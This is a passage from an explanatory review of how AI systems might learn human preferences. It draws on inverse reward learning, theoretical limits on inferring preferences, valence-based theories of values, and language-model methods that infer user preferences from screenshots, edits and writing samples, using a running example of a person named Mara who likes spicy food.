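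This is encouraging for general statements, but a program wrote the descriptions. It sorted situations and actions into 10,000 groups and reported the average true reward of each, which is much finer and more accurate than a statement like "she likes spicy food". Metz and colleagues also used the choice formula for only some of the feedback. They trained the model to match the numbers in the ratings and descriptions directly, so their working system doesn't treat all behaviour as choice, though they discuss how it could.

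*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. It studies how a teacher should choose feedback and environments to give the learner the most information about the reward.

### Whether people reason this way about each other

If this is a good way to infer what someone likes, people may already be doing something similar. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, compared two accounts of how people infer preferences. On one account, people have a rough model of how likes lead to decisions, and use it to work backwards from a decision to the likes behind it. On the other, they draw conclusions directly from visible features of the decision, for example "the more options she turned down, the more she must like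 the one she chose".

The researchers gave 43 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed a choice between bags of candy, with up to five kinds of candy in all, and marked the bag that someone had taken, which always contained a particular candy, x. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked x. Taking a bag of only x over a bag of four other candies ranked highest. Choices where every bag contained x, or where there was only one bag, ranked lowest.

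The inverse model used the same exponential formula as inverse reinforcement learning. It started by assuming that people like nearly all candies to some degree, then updated by Bayes' rule. Its ranking of the cards differed from the students' average ranking by only 2.3 places per card. For the rival account, the researchers listed ten features, such as the number of candies taken and the number of bags turned down, and looked for the combination that best fitted each student. For most students, matching the inverse model took at least four features. For 14 students, a weighted sum of all ten still did worse than the inverse model.

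A second experiment replaced the candies with electric shocks to different parts of the body, and 42 students judged which choices showed that someone found a particular shock relatively tolerable. The results were less clear. The better of two versions of the inverse model was off by 4.3 places per card. After the researchers left out three outliers, an inverse model best fitted the average rankings of two groups totalling 20 people. Surface features did better for two smaller groups totalling 9 people, and the other 10 people did not fit into any group.

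Many people therefore seem to infer preferences by inverting a model of choice, at least when the options are pleasant. But every card showed all the options, so the experiments didn't test how people infer preferences when they have to guess what else someone could have done.

### Inventing the options

The analyst of Mara's walk home had to do that. Suppose the noodle bar was closed that evening and the analyst didn't know. Mara's real options were the curry house and no dinner, and if she were indifferent, she would have gone to the curry house half the time. One trip should raise the probability that she likes heat from 50 to 64 per cent, but the analyst would raise it to 76. After three such evenings, the analyst would be 97 per cent sure instead of 85.

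Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their main example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated learners with wrong choice sets in small grid worlds. In most trials, the error was too small to change what the learner went on to do. They also proved that errors cancel out on average if the person would have picked the same thing from either set and the learner is as likely to leave options out as to add them. The most harmful errors came when the learner's set included an excellent option that the person never had and lacked some options that she did have. In the worst case, the person's choice ranks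 last in the learner's set by her real preferences, but the learner treats it as a good choice and so comes to believe roughly the opposite of the truth.

If the person does something that isn't in the learner's set of options, the learner knows the set is wrong and can fall back on cautious behaviour. But a learner who wrongly thinks the noodle bar is open will see nothing odd in Mara's walk to the curry house.

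It is hard to decide which options Mara was choosing between at her dinners. If she was choosing how much to eat, the 8 tenths she eats with friends suggests that she enjoys the food. If she was choosing whether to stay at the table or go home, the long dinner is evidence that she likes the company. Both sets of options are reasonable, and the record of what she ate doesn't favour either.

### Separating what someone wants from how she plans

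An observer who was wrong about which options Mara had could correct the mistake by learning more about her evening. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Behaviour depends both on what an agent wants and on how she turns wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call her planner. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their proofs use planners without randomness, but the formula for noisy choice gives a simple illustration. An agent with β = 1 whose two options have rewards of 1 and 0 takes the first 73 per cent of the time. Another agent has β = −1, so she tends to pick what is worse for her, and her rewards for the same options are −1 and 0. Since β times the reward is again 1 and 0, she also takes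 the first option 73 per cent of the time. An observer can't tell from their choices that the first agent usually gets what she wants and the second usually doesn't.

Mara may therefore like hot food, or she may dislike it and reliably choose against her own tastes. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and does what Mara does. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one between heat and company, which a hot dinner eaten alone would start to resolve.

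When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward function and planner together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't rule out the account in which Mara hates curry. Some absurd accounts are also about as short as possible. One is that Mara wants nothing and just acts as she does, and another is that whatever she does at each moment is exactly what she wanted. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to record her particular biases, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for a bottle of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it.

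All these accounts make the same predictions about Mara's behaviour, but which one is right matters a great deal when an assistant is choosing dinner for her. Asking her isn't enough by itself to find out, because her answer is also behaviour. A learner that takes seriously the possibility that she always acts against her wishes must also allow that she might always misreport them.

The obvious reply is to assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such assumptions. They note that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Their result shows that inferring preferences requires assumptions of this kind, which they call normative, whether the evidence is purchases or wider behaviour. A philosopher such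 as Thoma, who takes preference to be just choice, avoids the problem by definition, but then can't describe Mara as reliably choosing what she dislikes.

A positive β alone is a crude model of people, because their mistakes are often systematic. If Mara means to cook but goes into the curry house whenever she smells it, a learner that allows only for random errors will, after enough evenings, infer that she prefers curry to cooking. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built learners that allow for specific weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to the immediate future, and infer the weakness and the preferences together. A psychologist has to supply the list of weaknesses. Another approach starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adapts it to the agent's behaviour. This requires less psychology but still assumes that people are not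 too far from rational. A more ambitious proposal treats biases as sensible ways to use limited brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they reject its premise that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

They also suggest looking at how the agent reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confident play that his hand is better than hers. She calls in both cases, although the rewards are opposite. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether it had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, we would have to know which states of her brain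 represent the cards and which represent Bob.

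## Preferences as concepts formed from good and bad experiences

An observer would have to know what was going on in Alice's mind to tell whether she wanted Bob's money or his good opinion. A third view defines preferences by what goes on in the mind. On this view, "Mara likes spicy food" means that Mara has a concept of spicy food and that a series of good meals has attached a good feeling to it. That feeling affects what she orders, but it also makes her smile at a menu and look forward to a spicy dinner. She could like spicy food even if someone else had chosen every meal she ever ate.

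Sotala proposed this view to designers of AI systems that learn what people value. His term "values" can include any concept a person has, so it covers both a taste for chillies and a desire for autonomy.

### What a ranking leaves out

Economics and decision theory treat a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the agent and the world and outputs a decision. Sotala grants that this has been very useful to economists, because it lets them model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. But he thinks it fails as a definition of what people value, for more serious reasons than the well-known finding that people violate the axioms of utility theory.

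One problem is inner conflict, as when a drug addict wants a drug and also wants not to want it. In the Less Is More test for young children, a child sees a tray of five treats and a tray of two, points at one, and gets the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. If we took their behaviour at face value, we'd conclude that they prefer two treats to five. A preference ranking also leaves out how things feel, so it doesn't distinguish a compulsion from a pleasure, and it doesn't explain how someone's values will change.

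It also doesn't explain how people extend their values to new situations. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala's intuitive explanation is that the change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew that people had favoured unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked this out.

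In an interview with Creighton (2019) for *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, Sotala made a similar point: "Utility functions describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior." For example, a driver who has always taken the slow road to save money would not take it while having a heart attack.

These criticisms apply more to some methods in the previous two sections than to others. Models that put weights on attributes can predict choices between curries nobody has tasted yet, and the learners that Owain Evans and his colleagues built can allow for a child who struggles to point away from what she wants. But these methods estimate the weights without explaining where they came from, so they can't predict how one terrible meal would change them. More broadly, Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether a machine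 that follows people's preferences is also following their values.

### From rewards to concepts

Sotala starts with evolution, which favours organisms that leave more descendants. No organism can observe its own lifetime success at this, so evolution can instead give it a reward function that makes food feel good and injury feel bad, because seeking food and avoiding injury helped its ancestors.

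A reward comes from what is happening now, whereas a value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. For a hungry person, sitting at a table in a good curry house has high value even before any food arrives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizing Sotala's argument in *New paper*, writes that our preferences correspond to the rewards we expect rather than to the rewards themselves.

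Since nobody meets the same situation twice, a value function is useful only if the learner can tell which situations are alike. Sotala thinks learners use concepts to do this. If an organism can get from any of four situations to a fifth where it receives a reward, it should develop one concept for all four, however different they look. He points to an artificial agent that DeepMind trained on 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of Space Invaders, some screens that looked different but had similar value lay close together, while screens that looked alike but differed in value lay further apart. This shows that learning from reward can produce such groupings, though it is only weak evidence that people's concepts form the same way.

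He defines human values as "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". People come to value these concepts, and the situations associated with them, for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function in the good or bad feeling attached to each concept, which he calls an affective gloss. The feeling depends on context, so the idea of a curry may be attractive before dinner and unpleasant after it.

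Only some of these values remain when the original source of reward disappears. Suppose Mara came to like spicy food because she ate it with friends, and then moved to another city. If she still likes it without them, spicy food has become what Sotala calls an intrinsic value, but if its appeal fades, it was an instrumental one.

### How one meal changes the next prediction

Sotala doesn't give a formula for this process, but a simple one from reinforcement learning shows how it could work. Suppose Mara notices two features of a meal, whether it is spicy and whether she is with friends. Each feature has a weight, which starts at 0, and she predicts the reward from a meal by adding up the weights of the features it has. Afterwards she compares the prediction with the reward she actually got:

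prediction error = reward − predicted reward

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × prediction error, for each feature that was present

The learning rate, 0.1, sets how much a single meal can change a weight. Suppose she eats spicy food with friends three times, and each meal gives a reward of 1.

| Meal | Predicted reward | Prediction error | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
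| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.244 |

After two meals, Mara would predict a reward of 0.18 from a spicy meal eaten alone, although she has never had one, so she has learned something general from particular meals. But the rule does not distinguish which feature made them good. If she keeps eating spicy meals with friends, both weights will approach 0.5, and she will expect half the usual pleasure from spicy food eaten alone. The correct prediction is 0 if she enjoyed the meals only for the company and 1 if she enjoyed them only for the chilli.

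The evidence supports heat and company equally, as her six dinners did. The learning rule splits the credit equally between them, and its weights don't show that the split was arbitrary.

Eating a spicy meal alone would start to correct the mistake. If Mara does this after the first two meals and gets no reward, the prediction error is −0.18, and the weight on spiciness falls from 0.18 to 0.162. But she has to try it, which she is less likely to do if her early experiences were bad. If her friends quarrelled while eating a hot curry and the evening gave a reward of −1, both weights would fall to −0.1. She might then avoid spicy food and never find out that the spice hadn't caused the bad evening.

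The same experiences in a different order can also produce a different general preference. Suppose Mara first eats many mild meals with friends, each with a reward of 1, until the weight on friends is close to 1. When she then eats spicy food with them, the reward is about what she expected, so the weight on spiciness barely increases. Psychologists call this blocking. If the spicy meals had come first, both weights would have approached 0.5, and the mild meals would then have raised the weight on friends to 1 while leaving spiciness at 0.5.

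People's likings may not follow this rule so closely. *The ins and outs of pleasure*, a thesis on the role of pleasure in behaviour, reports an experiment in which blocking didn't occur. Liking spread from something pleasant to everything that appeared alongside it. If that holds more widely, people credit a pleasant experience to even more things than the formula predicts, and Mara could come to like spicy food, the restaurant's wallpaper and the song that was playing.

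To turn this rule into a full value function, we have to include rewards that come later. The learner then treats the value of the next state as part of what it has just received:

prediction error = reward + value of the next state − value of the present state

Suppose Mara has had two good meals, and a friend messages her to suggest a third. The message gives no reward, but it leads to a dinner she values at 0.36, so the value she assigns to the message rises from 0 to 0.036. Sotala thinks fears spread in the same way. Someone afraid of snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest one.

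### Whether feelings store the value function

Sotala cites studies in which people's feelings about an idea predicted what they did or supported. In one, teenagers' feelings about the images that came to mind when they thought about health-related behaviours, such as smoking, predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of people's general worldview. These results fit his account, but they would also appear if people came to feel good about things they already did or supported for other reasons.

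An experiment on rats is more informative. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but when their bodies are short of salt they start to want them, even before they have tasted salt in that condition. The weights in Mara's example couldn't produce this change, because every earlier taste would have lowered the weight on salt and no later experience has raised it. The brain must be able to recalculate the value of salt from the body's present needs. This supports Sotala's claim that the feeling attached to a concept depends on context, but it also means a value function can't be just a running average of past rewards.

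He also acknowledges that the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that the brain may have several systems that learn from reward. The theory deals with inner conflict better than a preference ranking does, but only in part. It can describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user, but it doesn't fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway.

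### Wanting and liking

Sotala focuses on feelings of liking because he thinks things we want without liking are closer to unwanted compulsions, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Steven Byrnes (2023) builds a similar theory around something closer to wanting. He defines valence as a brain signal that determines whether a thought stays in mind. If the thought "I could open the window" has positive valence, it persists and may lead to action, but if its valence is negative, the brain discards it and looks for another thought.

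In Byrnes's account, a thought can have positive valence without being pleasant. Someone who feels cold may climb the stairs to get a sweater because the thought "I'm getting a sweater" is attractive, even if they don't enjoy the climb. Valence attaches to thoughts rather than activities, so going to the gym can be appealing when a person thinks of keeping a New Year's resolution and unappealing when she thinks of how loud, cold and smelly the gym is.

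In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. A learning process then estimates the valence of new thoughts from the valence of earlier ones. As a rough model, he treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on what the person is paying attention to. Mara's two features work much like this, except that in Byrnes's model attention can change the result. The same curry may appeal to her when she thinks about the chilli and put her off when she thinks about heartburn.

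An obvious problem for this model is that someone who hates exams loves the thought that exams are over, although that thought contains the idea of exams. Byrnes replies that people's concepts are more complicated than this, so "exams being over" could have a positive valence of its own. This answers the objection but makes the model hard to test, because we can explain away any exception by adding another concept. Byrnes says he doesn't know the details of how concepts work and wouldn't publish them if he did, because he thinks they would help people build artificial general intelligence.

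Byrnes's account of what it means to like a concept doesn't depend on the averaging. If "spicy food" has positive valence for Mara, her brain is using a rule of thumb: the more a plan involves spicy food, the more likely it is to be worth doing. This isn't a judgement about any particular meal, and the rule gets less reliable as the concept gets broader. His example is religion, which covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed souvenir he once bought at the Vatican. Someone with a strong feeling about religion as a whole will either misjudge some particular cases or narrow the concept to exclude them.

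What a learner concludes about Mara's preferences can depend on whether it looks for wanting or liking. If she often craves a second helping but doesn't enjoy it, a learner using Byrnes's valence would record the second helping as something she wants, while one following Sotala would give more weight to her lack of enjoyment.

### Worley's account of values

Gordon Worley ties values to valence more closely than either of them does. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* starts from the philosopher Peter Carruthers's argument that valence represents value. On Carruthers's account, pain makes something seem bad in roughly the way that a glance at a screen makes it seem to have about thirty dots. Worley objects that this explains valence, which is simple, in terms of value, which is more complicated. He proposes that the brain constructs values by combining many valence signals.

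Worley takes much of his evidence from Carruthers. Valence seems to depend on a single brain network, which lets people compare very different options on one scale. Tylenol can dull grief and other social pain as well as physical pain, and it also dulls pleasure. Worley calls his argument a sketch and says he is betting that future neuroscience will support it.

In his model, many systems in the brain each assign a number to the world as the person perceives it. We can write these numbers as v₁(x), v₂(x) and so on for a perceived state x. The brain combines them into one:

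p(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x))

The person finds state x at least as good as state y exactly when p(x) ≥ p(y). Economists use this kind of ranking too, but Worley derives it from valence instead of assuming it. The model describes a person at one moment, and he suspects that lasting values may be something people attribute to themselves afterwards. On this view, Mara's liking for spicy food may be only a pattern across many moments, whereas Sotala treats it as a concept she carries from one meal to the next.

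In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley describes preferences as regularities in what an agent does, which come after its decisions rather than causing them. He allows an exception for people who notice their own preferences and take them into account. He also points out that "I like cake better than cookies" can lead to circular preferences if someone applies it everywhere, while "I like cake better than cookies at this precise moment" is little help in predicting what that person will want tomorrow.

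### The right level of description

One commenter on *Values, Valence, and Alignment* objected that people don't try to maximise valence. Most people would refuse a drug that maximised their valence, even though valence shaped the preferences that make them refuse. The commenter argued that we would still have to look at behaviour to find out what those preferences are, and would face much the same philosophical problems as before. Worley replied that watching neurons also means watching behaviour, but in so much more detail that the observer can make smaller assumptions about what the person values.

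Charlie Steiner, replying to the 2020 agenda, accepted that the brain plausibly uses valence as a single measure to rate most decisions, but denied that this makes valence the same thing as human values. He argued that when we call someone an agent who prefers one thing and could have done another, we describe her at a higher level than her physical parts. Preferences belong to that level, so a learner should aim to describe them there. Similarly, an engineer could measure every current in a chess computer and still need the language of chess to say that it was protecting its queen.

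Worley answered that understanding values is "also a neuroscience problem". The higher level matters, he wrote, but we also need to know how neurons produce what we recognise there as value. He conceded that Steiner was probably right to object to placing preferences strictly after decisions.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the robot and the vase, said it isn't obviously easier to model what produces something than to model the thing itself, and that he finds humans much easier to model than evolution. Worley agreed that his approach is harder. He pursues it because he expects that a powerful AI system working from an approximate measure of human values would end up far from those values. Shah replied that Worley had asserted this without arguing for it.

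Steiner seems right about what the learner is trying to find in a case like "Mara likes spicy food". That statement is about a person and a kind of food, and a list of brain signals wouldn't tell a cook what to make until someone translated it into those terms. Worley's approach could still help establish whether the statement is true. The amount Mara ate can't show whether the food or the company pleased her, but a good enough record of what she felt at each dinner might.

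### What a learner could observe

On this view, a learner can use evidence other than choices. It can watch Mara's face when she takes the first bite, ask her how she feels, or measure her physiological responses. If she looks happy when her friends arrive but hardly reacts to the food, that is evidence that she likes the company more than the food.

Each kind of evidence needs interpretation. Heart rate measures arousal, which can be high in both pleasant and unpleasant states, so a racing heart doesn't show whether Mara likes the curry or fears it. In *The ins and outs of pleasure*, people didn't move faster to approach strongly emotional stimuli, and the thesis offers an explanation of earlier findings of this kind that doesn't involve emotion, though participants did press a trigger harder for tasty snacks than for bland ones. Byrnes argues that when someone says "I'm going to quit smoking",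 how it feels to say so influences her more than how it would feel to quit, so even sincere reports lean towards what the speaker and her listeners admire.

When Mara smiles over a spicy curry with friends, she is reacting to the whole evening, so the learner must also assume which concepts she uses. It must then decide whether wanting, liking or both should count as her preference. Observation alone can't settle that choice, just as it can't settle the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

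Sotala suggests that a learner should first work out what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For a situation the map doesn't cover, the learner could simulate how much reward she would get from living in it. Where her concepts conflict, it could predict which side she would choose if she thought about each in turn until one felt right. But resolving one conflict may weaken her feelings on the losing side, which may affect how she resolves the next one. The ranking could therefore depend on which conflict she considered first, even if the learner had mapped all her feelings correctly.

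## Inferring written statements from everyday behaviour

The fourth view uses concepts a language model already has, whereas Sotala's learner would need a map of Mara's concepts and feelings, which nobody yet knows how to make. The model has learned from a vast amount of text how people talk about food, work and one another, so its vocabulary includes "spicy", "sociable" and "in a hurry". Researchers give the model a record of what a person did and have it write down what that person is like. They don't have to work out what else the person could have done, or decide beforehand that spiciness is worth recording.

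Most of this research uses records of what people do on their computers, how they edit drafts, or how they write. Related methods have a language model explain someone's choices between pairs of options, but records of everyday behaviour don't include the options a person turned down.

### From screenshots to propositions

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that tracks activity on a person's screen and keeps a list of statements about her, which they call a general user model. Each statement, or proposition, is an ordinary sentence with a confidence score from 1 to 10. The list mixes likes with facts, moods and passing activities, so a fondness for planning trips can appear beside a note that she is fixing a bug.

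One model turns screenshots into text describing what is on the screen and what the user did. A filter removes anything she probably wouldn't want recorded, such as her banking password. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then writes a short explanation of what she seems to be doing, a proposition that follows from it, and a confidence score. It also estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date. The model is instructed to be conservative, because she may only have glanced at an open application.

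Next, the system searches its list for older propositions with similar wording, favouring recent ones. The language model labels each one as nearly identical, similar or unrelated. If any are related, the model reads the old and new propositions and the evidence behind them, then writes a revised version with a new score.

In one example, screenshots show the study's first author switching between a paper and a video of an ice cream recipe. From these, the model generates the proposition "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. A second proposition, also with a confidence of 6, is that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

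The first author admits to the habit, but someone who watched one video and later sent a colleague a recipe she had asked for could leave a similar record. One set of screenshots is not enough to support even "periodically", and two episodes are not enough to support "regularly distracted". The instructions reserve scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence, and neither episode directly shows how often the user does this.

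### How often the propositions are true

Eighteen people tested the system on the last 200 emails in their inboxes. Each then marked 30 propositions as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions.

| Version | Propositions marked true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 |
| Revises propositions, but without searching the whole list | 73% | 0.36 |
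| Writes propositions from one email at a time | 74% | No confidence scores |

The differences in accuracy are too small to be meaningful, so statements inferred from a single email were true about as often as the full system's. But participants preferred the full system's statements, which won 62 per cent of their comparisons, against 46 and 42 per cent for the reduced versions.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence given to each proposition and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Perfect predictions score 0, and a confidence of 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) it would have got by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the proportion that were true. Overall, the individual confidence scores were hardly more useful than that average, although participants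 marked every proposition with the highest confidence as true.

In a second study, five people who knew the researchers directly or through one other person ran the system on their own computers for five days. They judged 79 per cent of the propositions true, but the system's Brier score was 0.28, worse than if it had given every proposition a probability of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the error to underconfidence. This is safer than overconfidence, but it means that a score of 6 can't be read as a 60 per cent chance that a proposition is true.

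A proposition can also be true but reveal very little about a particular person. Participants confirmed that one "values their privacy and is interested in how their personal information is used", and that another knew investments can lose money. Both statements would fit most adults. The researchers compared the system only with reduced versions of itself, so the results don't show how often one participant's propositions would be true of another. They also don't give a separate figure for likes, which are harder to establish than facts such as someone's employer.

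Some of the mistakes came from treating everything in an inbox as evidence about its owner. A phishing email led to a false but fairly confident proposition about one participant's interests. Other models gave too much weight to a recent purchase or a single hobby.

### Learning from edits to a draft

Edits are better evidence, because the person made them herself. Suppose an assistant drafts Mara's emails. It writes three polite paragraphs to invite a friend to dinner, and she cuts them to two lines. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) sets up this problem as a repeated task called PRELUDE. In each round, the assistant receives material such as notes for an email, guesses the user's preference in words, and writes a draft, which the user then edits. The assistant's goal is to minimise the total number of tokens (words or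 pieces of words) that she inserts, deletes or replaces over all the rounds.

The CIPHER algorithm stores a written preference with each past task. For a new task, it finds the one or five past tasks with the most similar material, has a language model merge the preferences stored with them into one, and writes a draft that follows it. If Mara changes the draft by no more than a set amount, CIPHER stores the merged preference with the new task. If she changes more, it has the model write the preference that best explains her edits and stores that instead. CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model, so everything it has learned about Mara is in sentences she can read and correct.

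Storing preferences by task means that a preference for "short and informal" writing, learned from Mara's emails to friends, need not affect a letter to her landlord. This matters in the tests, where GPT-4 played the user and had a different hidden preference for each of five kinds of document to summarise and four kinds of email to write. The table gives the total cost over 200 tasks, in thousands of tokens.

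| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48.3 | 31.1 |
| One preference for every kind of document, updated after each edit | 57.9 | 26.9 |
| CIPHER, using five past tasks | 33.0 | 10.1 |
| True preference supplied | 6.6 | 1.9 |

For summaries, inferring a single preference for every kind of document worked worse than learning no preferences. The edits were evidence about the user, but the statement inferred from them was too general.

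CIPHER did much better, though its drafts still needed far more editing than drafts written with the true preference. The preferences it inferred were closer to the correct hidden preference than to any of the others 48 per cent of the time for summaries (chance is 20 per cent) and 47 per cent of the time for emails (chance is 25 per cent). Seven people compared its summaries with those of the best rival, which showed the model past edits without stating a preference, and favoured CIPHER in 73 per cent of 15 pairs. But the researchers wrote all the preferences, so the study doesn't show whether CIPHER can find out what a real person likes.

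*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) instead uses edits to train the language model. This could improve Mara's drafts without producing a statement about her.

### Learning from writing samples

An edited draft still contains much of what the assistant wrote. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* that drafts influence how users write, and that accepting a draft doesn't show whether it was excellent or just good enough. They also criticise the hidden preferences in Gao's test, because four of the five sets for summaries included something like "short", "brief" or "concise", and some of the preferences matched what a language model does anyway.

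The PROSE method learns a user's preferences from texts she writes from scratch. The language model attempts the same task using its current description of her preferences, compares its text with hers, and changes the description to reduce the difference. It repeats this with the new description, for up to five rounds.

PROSE next checks whether the description holds beyond a single text. It splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis". The model then scores each part against up to three relevant earlier samples, from −2 if a sample contradicts it to 2 if the sample confirms it. PROSE drops any part whose average score is too low. In one case it removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted one passage but not the user's writing in general.

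In the main test, GPT-4o simulated the user and supplied five samples for each set of preferences. A language model rated from −2 to 2 how well the assistant's texts followed the true preferences, and separately judged how closely the inferred description matched those preferences. The figures are averages over four language models.

| Method | Text follows the preferences | Description matches them |
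|---|---|---|
| No preference | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| CIPHER, using five past tasks | 0.09 | 1.46 |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Past samples, without a description | 1.37 | None |
| PROSE with past samples | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| True preference supplied | 1.83 | 3.87 |

PROSE produced far better texts than CIPHER, although its descriptions of the user's preferences were hardly more accurate. One reason may be that different descriptions can lead to similar texts. When the user wanted something "in the style of a tweet", the models tended to infer that she wanted emojis and one or two hashtags. Following those rules produces a text that looks like a tweet, but the rules misdescribe what she wanted. This is another case of underdetermination, since the same text can fit both a general statement and several narrower ones.

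The assistant also did better on average with the samples alone than with PROSE's description, so imitating someone's style doesn't require a statement of what she likes. But the description takes up about a tenth of the space in the prompt, and the user can correct it. Combining the two worked best. In a comparison by 16 people, the combination beat samples alone 69 per cent of the time and CIPHER 92 per cent.

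The check against earlier samples improved the texts by only 1.7 points on a scale where no preference counts as 0 and the true preference as 100. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the parts of the description it removed rarely changed what the assistant wrote. Removing them would matter more to a user who wanted the description itself to be true.

PROSE also requires more of people than CIPHER does. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) points out that a system would probably be worse to use if people had to write summaries from scratch just to give it something to learn from.

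### Next actions and lasting habits

Predicting what someone does next is a stricter test of what a system has learned about her. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of screenshots from 20 people's phones, which a model had converted into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. Its predictor, LongNAP, reads a user's last 16 actions and writes down a guess about what she is doing. It uses this guess to search its earlier notes on her, which might record that she puts off writing or prefers a certain messaging app. It then revises the guess and predicts her next eight actions. Training rewards LongNAP according to how closely its predictions resemble what she did next, which another language model scores from 0 to 1.

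The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP averaged 0.38, while Gemini 3.0 Flash, a more capable model without this training, scored 0.26 using only the recent actions and 0.27 when it could also use the person's longer history. Only 17 per cent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which most of the actions are right. Among the tenth of predictions it was most confident about, 26 per cent did. The same language model scored predictions in both training and testing, which could have inflated LongNAP's results, but two of the researchers also preferred its predictions in 79 per cent of comparisons.

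Predicting what someone will do on a phone in the next few minutes doesn't require much knowledge of their lasting likes. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests that knowledge more directly. It contains histories for 114 invented users, spread over hundreds of sessions about food, travel, finance and software, in which no single session establishes a habit. A system then has to choose which of four actions fits the user. The wrong answers include applying a habit outside its usual context, following a habit the user has given up, and treating a suggestion the user never accepted as the user's own preference.

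The best of eight memory systems chose correctly 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The same language model reached 42 per cent when it was given a compressed version of the whole history instead. The best score was 55 per cent for travel but only 25 per cent for software. Finding the evidence was only part of the difficulty, because the models still made many mistakes when the researchers gave them the relevant sessions. Human reviewers who read the same kind of evidence agreed on the answer at least 93 per cent of the time in every subject.

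A difference in tasks helps explain why these results seem inconsistent with the 76 per cent accuracy of the email propositions. The email system could choose which statements to make, whereas a system in *HABIT-Bench* has to know when a particular habit applies. A vague statement that is true of nearly everybody doesn't help with that.

Invented users may also be more consistent than real ones, or inconsistent in different ways. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) presents a test collection built from real people's visual archives, covering more than six years, with the owners' notes on what the images meant to them.

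### Where the generalisation comes from

When a language model infers a general statement from one email or two ice cream recipes, it relies mostly on prior information about people.

Suppose all that a learner knows about Mara is that she once ordered a vindaloo. Suppose also that 40 per cent of people like spicy food, that 30 per cent of those people would order the vindaloo, and that only 3 per cent of everyone else would. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Mara likes spicy food is

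(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.03) ≈ 0.87

One order is enough to support a fairly confident general statement. But all three numbers in the calculation describe other people, and the order is the only fact about Mara. Language models don't do this calculation. In their paper on general user models, though, Shaikh and colleagues say that we can loosely interpret what a model does with evidence in its prompt as Bayesian updating.

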